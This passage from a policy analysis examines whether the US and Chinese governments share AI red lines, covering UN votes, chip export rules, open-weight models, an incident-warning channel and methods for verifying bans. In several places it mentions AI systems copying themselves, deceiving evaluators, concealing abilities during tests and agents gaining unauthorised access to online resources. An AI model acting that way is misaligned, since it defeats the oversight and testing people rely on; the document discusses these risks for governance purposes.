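| US, federal | Defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Law, but a statement of policy without penalties | Supports human action in carrying out nuclear decisions | 2 |
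| US, federal | Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, 2023 version | Binding within the military | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | 3, within the military |
| US, federal | AI Action Plan, 2025 | Guidance | Calls for tests of frontier models for national security risks | 1 |
| California | SB 53 | Law | Requires safety plans and incident reports | 3, for safeguards |
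| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Law | Bans social scoring by state and local government, among other uses | 3 |

### Limits that domestic law and treaties already share

The best evidence for shared limits comes from older concerns on which both China and Western governments already have binding rules. One is impersonation, which the organisers of the Global Call list as one of their ten examples. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required a conspicuous label on services that simulate human conversation and could mislead the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot that poses as a human in order to sell something or influence a vote.

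Developers and users on both sides therefore already face level 3 rules against some kinds of impersonation. The rules overlap but are not identical. California's is the narrowest, and it covers only one American state. Still, a government that agreed to an international rule on impersonation would mostly be promising to keep a law it already has.

The case is even stronger for weapons of mass destruction. China and the United States are both parties to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which forbid states to develop such weapons by any method, including with AI, or to help anyone else acquire them. In 2004 both countries voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

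The chemical weapons ban reaches level 4, because international inspectors can check compliance. The biological weapons ban is equally binding but has no inspectors. For AI, the unsettled question is how far a developer's responsibility extends. A company that knowingly helps terrorists make a nerve agent commits a crime in both countries, but the treaties do not clearly cover a company that publishes a general-purpose model that strangers later use to make one. To cover that case, governments would have to extend a prohibition they already accept.

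### Is common wording a common limit?

Critics reply that governments can use the same words and mean different things, or nothing. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is a good example of a text that should not be counted as a shared red line. All UNESCO members, including China, adopted its principle that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but Chinese police use facial recognition on a vast scale. The United States was not a member at the time, so it made no promise.

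The objection is convincing for most of the texts about loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration, the Chinese framework and SB 53 describe similar dangers, but no government has used them to forbid a model that can copy itself or deceive its evaluators. A shared description of a risk helps negotiators skip the argument over whether the danger is real, but they would still not know whether either government would give up the capability.

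The objection is weaker for nuclear decisions and for chemical and biological weapons, because there is more evidence than similar wording. Each government published the limit on nuclear decisions as its own position, and each has a strong interest in keeping it. Treaties and criminal laws back the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

Defenders can also reply that arms control has often begun with a short joint statement. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed this statement in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear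 risks.

The history of that sentence supports the critics too. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022. Within weeks, Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert. The sentence helped in the 1980s because negotiators followed it with definitions, limits and inspections.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments published the same sentence on human involvement in military decisions, that limit would rise to level 2. They would still have to define a "major" military action. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the limit would work.

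## The case that governments do not share the scientists' red lines

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted the scientists' five red lines, and people who hold this view think the omission is deliberate. Both governments have turned down texts much milder than the Beijing statement, including some with no legal force. They are also competing to build the systems that red lines would restrict. On this view, the leaders' remarks about human control were easy to make because they required no concessions. The two governments' responses to texts that would require concessions are better evidence of what they accept.

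### American refusals since September 2025

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 24 September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

Six weeks later, the United States voted against two resolutions in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. One of them, on military AI, urged states to address the technology's opportunities and dangers and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026. The American delegation objected that this could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, under President Biden.

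In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel reviews evidence and has no power over governments. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, nevertheless called it an overreach and said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She also complained about how the UN had chosen the members and warned that authoritarian governments could influence international bodies.

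Trump himself used the broadest language, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). Taken literally, opposition to "anything to control or stifle SI" would rule out a treaty with China as well as a UN regulator.

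The reply is that most of these objections are about who would be in charge. A promise between two governments would not create a global regulator or give any third country influence over American companies, so Lovelace's reasons do not apply to it. In the same APEC speech, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and a day later he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi. His administration also does not object to every international prohibition. In September 2025 he told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to check compliance.

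This reply shows only that an agreement with China remains possible. The administration has not named, in a UN text or anywhere else, any AI capability that American developers should be forbidden to build.

### Chinese refusals

China took part in a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 but did not sign the resulting "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) makes the document sound stronger than it was, since it had no legal force and set no penalties. The refusal is more striking because signing would have had few consequences for China. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so China's reasons are unclear.

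Two months later, Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible if China accepts a requirement for human control over the final decision but not over the earlier steps that "all actions" would include. China may also have disliked the setting, because South Korea, an American ally, had organised the summit with Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya.

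China's record at the UN looks more cooperative than that of the United States. China voted for the scientific panel, and in November 2026 it voted for a Russian draft resolution on civilian AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Nakanune.ru (2026), a Russian news site, lists China, India and Brazil among those in favour. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

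The Russian draft sets no red lines of the kind the scientists proposed. According to the Russian outlet CNews (2026), it supports the UN as a forum, respect for human rights and wider access to the technology for developing countries, and opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made a related complaint at the Security Council in September 2026, saying that opposition to global rules would help certain major powers keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

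China has a motive for supporting global AI governance that has little to do with loss of control. International rules could give it and its partners more influence over a technology that American companies lead. China's support for the UN's role in AI is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a ban on self-improving systems. American hostility to the UN is also weak evidence that the United States would refuse such a ban.

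### Votes on military AI

General Assembly votes on weapons are the clearest record of government positions on particular limits. The table draws on the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) and, for the earlier vote on autonomous weapons, its *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. These records name only the states that voted against or abstained, so "for or absent" means a country did neither.

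| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, Dec 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Military AI in general, Dec 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | For or absent | For or absent | For or absent |
| Autonomous weapons, Dec 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent |
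| Autonomous weapons, Nov 2023 (committee vote) | 164–5–8 | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent |

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that China abstained in the nuclear vote, and UN records show that it abstained in the two votes on autonomous weapons. None of the four countries voted for the text on nuclear command, although all four had by then accepted in some form that humans should control nuclear weapons.

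The nuclear resolution demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, which RSIS says includes the equipment for monitoring threats, planning, managing forces and carrying out orders. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this principle. The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI in these systems. China's reasoning was similar, according to RSIS, and Russia considered the debate premature because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed it among themselves.

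The Western explanation supports this view, because a red line applies whatever the benefits, and governments that want the benefits taken into account are asking for something else. The systems they want to keep also pose some of the danger. Militaries have few real examples for training or testing software that recognises a nuclear attack, and an enemy might tamper with the data. Officers under pressure could trust a mistaken warning because it appears objective.

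But a government can vote against a resolution without rejecting the principle in it. Britain and France made a similar promise of their own in 2022 and still opposed the resolution in 2025. They evidently treat a promise in their own words differently from one worded by other states.

American policy also changed quickly. The United States did not oppose the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but it did in 2025. China abstained both times. It neither opposed nor abstained on the text on military AI, which only arranged further discussion.

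More recent talks have not narrowed the gap on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wide backing for another resolution in autumn 2026. In Geneva that November, seven countries led by Brazil and Austria, among others, proposed starting negotiations on rules for such weapons. The proposal failed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the conference worked by consensus, so any one country could block an agreement.

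None of these votes concerned self-copying, self-improvement or deception. The General Assembly has never held a vote on the Beijing lines, so neither the United States nor China has formally refused them. Supporters of this view have to infer a refusal from what the two governments did about weapons. The inference is reasonable for autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, because armed forces want those capabilities. It is weaker for a system that copies itself without permission, because armed forces have little use for software that nobody can call back.

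### Why a limit can look like a loss

Competition gives each government a reason to refuse limits even if it believes the scientists' warnings. In a hypothetical example, American developers are a year ahead, and the two countries are considering a ban on self-improving AI systems that would double the speed of research. If both comply, research slows in both and China remains behind. If only the United States complies, China catches up, and if only China complies, the American lead grows. A government that cares mainly about its position relative to its rival would want to keep developing the systems whatever the other did.

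China has another reason to be suspicious, because the United States already limits Chinese AI without accepting an equivalent limit itself. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Earlier controls focused on shipments of the chips.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). By a rough calculation, that equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. The rule can also apply to chips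 already installed abroad if their owner later starts providing that much computing power to Chinese companies.

The department said the aim was to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten national security, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule repealed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. The policy does not limit what OpenAI or Anthropic may build. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to restrain Chinese AI rather than dangerous AI in general.

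The United States and nine partners had announced an agreement on AI supply chains, the San Francisco Declaration, the day before the chip rule. It commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, energy supplies and computer networks. The partners, which include Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, also criticised "economic coercion" and "non-market policies", phrases that Western governments often use about China. VOA (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded by opposing closed and exclusive groupings.

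On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with the chip rule. The rule took effect two days later, on the day the leaders met. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Chinese account of the meeting contained a call for more coordination on AI safety and no mention of chips.

Critics of this view can cite the same episode, because Beijing kept its complaint about chips separate from its request for cooperation on safety, at least in public. The chip dispute therefore need not block safety cooperation. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades while negotiating limits on nuclear missiles.

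The invented example also treats being ahead as success, an assumption the scientists reject because they fear a system might escape from whoever built it. If American leaders believed that a self-improving system could get out of control in California, they would have reason to prohibit it even if China carried on, and the same reasoning applies to Chinese leaders and a system in Beijing. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how likely each government thinks loss of control is. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", which suggests that he considers loss of control unlikely or manageable.

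### Open-weight models and the London statement

China's promotion of open-weight models conflicts more directly with the scientists' proposals, especially the delayed release they recommended in London in April 2026. Three months later, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (quoted in Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

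Chinese companies compete partly by releasing their models openly. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot offer open-weight models at lower prices than the closed American ones. Open release also helps China's diplomacy. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, which would give developing nations an alternative to costly Western systems. He warned in Shanghai that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices".

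A delay would probably hurt developers of open-weight models more than developers of closed ones. A company with a closed model can give trusted customers early access, watch how they use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A company that publishes its weights can do none of this after release, so it would have to satisfy itself about the risks beforehand. Since most leading open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing might see the London proposal as a rule that favours American companies, even though the scientists had a safety reason for treating open models differently.

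Xi's speech is inconclusive, though. The first of his four points about international AI development was openness, but in the second he called for awareness of risk and for secure, controllable AI. Webster compares this with a key Chinese regulation on generative AI, which requires the state to give equal emphasis to development and security. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

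China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a July 2026 Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Two of the report's three unnamed sources said the discussions covered open models as well as closed ones. The restrictions might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under China's national security law.

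A rule against supplying AI models to foreigners could slow the spread of dangerous models, since Chinese developers could hardly publish their weights online. But the reported aim is to keep valuable technology in China. A rule designed for that purpose would still allow Chinese companies to build a self-copying model and use it at home. It would also not require them to test the model before releasing it to domestic customers.

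Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, which Webster wrote the day after the Reuters report, suggests two possible signs of a policy change. Companies that used to publish their best models might keep them closed, or their open models might contain government-required limits. Alibaba kept its top model closed in 2026, but apparently for commercial reasons. Webster notes that the government already has the power to restrict open releases, and he infers that officials have not considered the security risks serious enough to use it.

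The American order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable in June 2026 was a similar step. It barred only foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, while Mythos remained available only to some trusted American organisations. Both governments are therefore willing to consider withholding a powerful model, which neither would have accepted a few years ago. But each has discussed this mainly as protection against foreigners, and a shared red line would also require each to restrict its own developers for the other side's benefit.

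### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is among the more pessimistic analysts. After the Washington summit in September 2026, he said its limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow, VOA reports. His reason was that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little interest in an agreement that would lock in the current ranking.

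Events since then mostly support McGuire. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and still published no joint limit, although the US Treasury secretary reported an unwritten agreement on military decisions. McGuire did think talks could help both governments understand the risks.

Other analysts expect little in the short term but are less sure that the limit is permanent. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council think tank ten days before the leaders' talks in Washington, noted that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda. Its title continues, "Don't count them out either." Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another US think tank, told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that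 summits are valuable if they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

Rivals can accept limits while competing, but they tend to accept those that are easier to verify or that cover weapons they have little use for. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, and went on conducting them for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The United States had given up its own biological weapons three years earlier, partly because it saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

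These agreements worked best where the parties placed little value on the forbidden activity or could detect it from outside. Several of the scientists' red lines meet neither condition. A self-improving AI system could be the most valuable thing a laboratory owns, and it would run on the laboratory's own computers, where outsiders would struggle to see it. AI that helps terrorists build a biological weapon is an exception, since neither government values it.

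## The case for incident warnings and shared testing before prohibitions

Some analysts want Washington and Beijing to start by warning each other about AI accidents and comparing how they test models before they consider prohibitions, because neither government could currently check whether the other was obeying a ban.

An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American magazine on security policy, makes this argument at length. AI has both civilian and military uses, cheating is hard to detect, and states do not want to disclose what their systems can do. Neither government knows how large AI's military advantages will be, so neither wants to limit itself yet. The great powers also have little interest in new treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

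Confidence-building measures require less of states than prohibitions do. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstandings. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies at sea, and in 1987 they agreed to open centres for reducing nuclear risk. The centres also began to handle cyber crises in 2013, which shows that a channel built for one danger can later serve another. But either side can easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that European states exchange under the Vienna Document.

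Cold War history doesn't show that warning agreements have to come before limits. In 1963 the superpowers agreed on the hotline less than two months before they signed the ban on most nuclear tests. In 1972 they signed the naval agreement a day before their first limits on nuclear missiles. They could accept those limits because satellites and other sensors let each side watch the other from a distance. Governments have no equivalent way to check most limits on AI, so the case for starting with warnings depends more on the difficulty of verification than on a lack of trust.

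### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 and made little progress. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* similarly reports that China saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, and the United States saw them as a matter of national security.

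Trump and Xi revived the idea at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where US officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

The September agreement set up a dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". Neither text defines an incident.

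The channel began as an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff, according to Yang (2026) in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bessent also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models.

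### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Xi raised AI safety with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, but as of 4 December 2026, no public report has emerged of a separate session of the dialogue or of the incident channel starting to operate. The White House had not published its own account of the leaders' meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

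The two governments may have held a session in private or may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. But they have publicised other talks quickly. China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of a working group on farm trade the day after it ended, as News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. In September, Chinese state media had also reported AI talks held during trade negotiations. The silence since Shenzhen is therefore weak evidence that the AI dialogue has fallen behind.

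### What would trigger a warning, and who would receive it

Experts who support the channel differ on which events it would be used for. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country, as OpenAI's agents did elsewhere in 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

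If an American AI agent entered a Chinese university's server and left without doing damage, Triolo's trigger would require a warning but Chan's would not. If Washington applied Chan's trigger while Beijing expected Triolo's, Beijing could discover the intrusion and conclude that Washington had hidden an attack, which is the kind of misunderstanding the channel is meant to prevent.

The two governments also have not decided who their contacts will be. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while the United States divides responsibility among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

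Speed is a further problem. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says Chinese officials will not communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An automated cyberattack could escalate within minutes. A channel this slow could still help both governments investigate an accident afterwards, but could not stop the first retaliation.

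### The information that neither government receives

Before either government can warn the other, it has to know what has happened inside its own companies. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, argues that neither government currently receives the information it would need to share. Lee studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Hedlin researches policy on open-weight models.

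In the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Congress has stalled on two bills that could change this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading American companies signed in September, commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines. A developer might therefore have to report an incident to California under SB 53 but not to the federal officials who would warn Beijing.

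The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and cyberattacks. It is not a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding. Federal testing is also small. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US government's testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released many more notable models than British ones did last year.

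China has the opposite problem. Its government has broad power over technology companies, and the internet regulator has recently demanded safety tests, ways to trace models and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share responsibility for supervising them, and some lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced specialists work at research institutes that have no authority to inspect a company's internal records or demand access to its best models.

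Lee and Hedlin want Washington to require tests of frontier models and to give external auditors a clear mandate and real independence. They want Beijing to connect the officials who have authority with experts. As a possible template for China, they point to an early framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI that sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full and release a yellow one in stages or to approved researchers. It holds back a red model pending review, so a red rating delays release but does not prohibit it.

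Each government could make most of these reforms alone, without trusting the other. They would also help with any later ban, since a government cannot enforce one on companies whose activities it does not know about. Triolo, too, thinks both countries need domestic reporting rules before they set a shared threshold for notifying each other.

### Nuclear-style safeguards

Security experts Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published recommendations in September 2026 that combine warnings with a few limits on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Both took part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

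Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start cyberattacks that use AI against the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and health care. He proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, because one country's defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

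The proposals only partly support the view that warnings should come first, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. Jiang proposes prohibitions and a hotline together. His red lines concern how armed forces use AI, and they resemble the limit on nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi accepted in 2024. He does not ask either country to give up self-improving models.

Verification would still be difficult. A country might notice an attack on its command systems but be unable to prove that no human had ordered it. Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

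### How a government could check a limit on AI

Researchers have proposed three main ways to check whether a developer is keeping an agreed limit. Each provides different information.

Chip and data-centre accounting is possible because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from a few manufacturers. Governments would register each chip when it left the factory, and its owner would declare where it was. Officials would then compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. A large data centre that appeared in the images but not in the declarations would be suspicious.

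Inspection would show what the chips are doing. A developer could save copies of a model at regular points during training, along with the data it used in between. Inspectors would choose two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them and check that it produced the second copy. If it did not, the developer had probably trained the model in some other way. Inspectors could also interview staff and read records of experiments.

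In shared evaluations, both countries would run the same tests on their models, such as tests for self-copying, or let a trusted third party run them.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Large undeclared data centres and missing chips | What declared chips compute, small projects, and chips that smugglers or undeclared factories supply |
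| Inspection | False training records and forbidden experiments at declared sites | Secret sites, and work that staff hide between visits |
| Shared evaluations | Dangerous abilities in the models that developers submit | Models that developers keep back, and abilities that a model conceals during tests |

A ban on self-improvement would be particularly hard to check. Suppose a laboratory secretly let an AI system design its successor. Chip accounting would show only that the laboratory's computers were in use. A shared test might show that the system was good at research, but not that anybody had used it this way. Inspectors would have the best chance, because they could look for experiments that no employee had designed. But they would have to read the laboratory's most valuable secrets, so the scientists in Venice asked for research into verification methods that protect private information.

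The 2025 research paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. The obstacle to verifying prohibitions is therefore partly political. The two governments could check more than they do now if they admitted each other's inspectors, but neither has shown any sign of wanting to.

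Sharing methods requires much less access than sharing results. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies, without bargaining over concessions. The meetings might also cover red lines and release restrictions once the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both countries to exchange incident reports and methods of evaluating models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

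The exchange of best practices that Bessent described would be a first step towards shared evaluations. Each side would learn how the other tests models, but not whether a particular model had passed.

### Why warnings might last and a ban might not

An example from game theory shows why the two kinds of agreement could fare differently. The illustrative numbers measure how good each outcome is for a government, and the first number in each pair is country A's.

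In the first game, each country decides whether to warn the other about its AI accidents.

| | B warns | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A warns | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| A stays silent | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both countries warn each other of accidents, each gets a payoff of 5, because neither mistakes the other's accidents for attacks. A country that stops warning avoids some embarrassment but risks retaliation for an accident it did not explain, so its payoff falls to 4. Neither has a reason to stop, so the arrangement lasts without inspectors.

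Warnings may be hard to start, however. If both countries are silent, one that begins to warn alone drops from 3 to 2, because it reveals its weaknesses and learns nothing in return. The two governments would have to begin together, which is a good reason for a formal dialogue.

In the second game, the countries have banned a valuable kind of AI, and each decides whether to comply.

| | B complies | B cheats |
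|---|---|---|
| A complies | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| A cheats | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both countries are better off if both comply than if both cheat. But if B complies, A can raise its result from 5 to 8 by cheating, and if B cheats, A still does better by cheating. B has the same incentives, so both cheat and each ends up with 3.

The chance of detection can change this. Suppose that B discovers A's cheating with probability p and responds with sanctions that reduce A's result to 2. On average, cheating then gives A:

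8 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 8 − 6p

Complying gives A 5, so A does better by complying when p, the chance of detection, is above 50 percent. Cheating gives A 6.8 if that chance is 20 percent, so the ban fails, but only 3.2 if it is 80 percent, so the ban can hold.

No single method has to be that good. Three methods that each had a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation would together have about a 66 percent chance if they failed independently. But all three would probably miss a secret data centre, so the real figure could be much lower.

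The required chance of detection also depends on how much successful cheating is worth. If it were worth 20 instead of 8, as it might be with self-improving AI, detection would have to be more than 83 percent likely. Detection must also come early enough. If B discovered the cheating only after A had gained most of the advantage, and A still ended up with 6, A would do better by cheating even if discovery were certain.

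The numbers rest on two assumptions that people on each side would dispute. The first is that a country loses by staying silent about accidents. If Washington used Chinese warnings as evidence for tighter chip controls, Beijing might value silence at 6, and the warning system would fail for the same reason as the ban. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

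The second assumption is that cheating on a ban is attractive. If leaders shared the scientists' fear of losing control and valued cheating at 4, each would comply as long as the other did, even without verification. Trump's remark on 20 November that "Whoever wins SI wins", which Global Times quotes from CBS News, suggests that he values cheating much more highly.

### Can warnings work without red lines?

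Supporters of red lines can reply that a warning system needs an agreed definition of what is unacceptable, because officials cannot report a dangerous event unless they know which events count as dangerous. On this view, governments that postpone red lines only delay the argument over that definition.

Some advocates of starting with warnings concede part of this. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* gives four functions for such a dialogue, listing shared definitions of risks and incidents first, before procedures for notifying the other side.

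But a definition of a reportable incident is easier to agree on than a prohibition. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses without banning every action that led to one. The United States and China could agree to report any AI agent that entered the other country's power grid without permission, even if they disagreed about which agents companies should be allowed to build. They could start with a short list of examples and add to it. An unnecessary warning does little harm, whereas a mistaken accusation that someone has crossed a red line could end a treaty.

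The reply is stronger for dangers that produce no incident until it is too late. Suppose a company's internal tests show that a model can copy itself, but the model has not tried to do so outside the laboratory. A system for reporting accidents would not require anyone to tell the other government. The governments could extend the duty to dangerous test results, but would then have to decide how capable is too capable, which is the question that red lines raise. Shared testing also leads to that question, because officials will eventually ask what should happen to a model that performs dangerously well.

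A warning also does not oblige anyone to stop. If an American company reported that it had lost control of a system, Beijing would know about the danger but would have no agreed right to demand a shutdown. This may not matter for an accident that both governments want to contain, but it would for a profitable project that one of them wants to continue.

Yang has a different objection to the hotline model. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states that know where they are, whereas companies and individuals all over the world use AI models. An accident with a Chinese open-weight model might happen in Brazil without Beijing or the developer hearing of it. Yang would prefer an early-warning system like those for infectious diseases, which would involve more countries than the two that agreed on the hotline.

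Jiang's proposals show that warnings and red lines are compatible. Governments could set up the incident channel now and also adopt the few military limits that both sides already say they support. The risk is that talks become a substitute for limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself, and the Asia Society Policy Institute sees a similar danger in summits. Without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process", according to the institute's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

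## Whether both sides would draw each line in the same place

Governments that agreed to ban self-copying AI would still need a test for whether a system breaks the ban. Competent teams have already run such tests and reached opposite conclusions.

### Self-copying: the Fudan experiments

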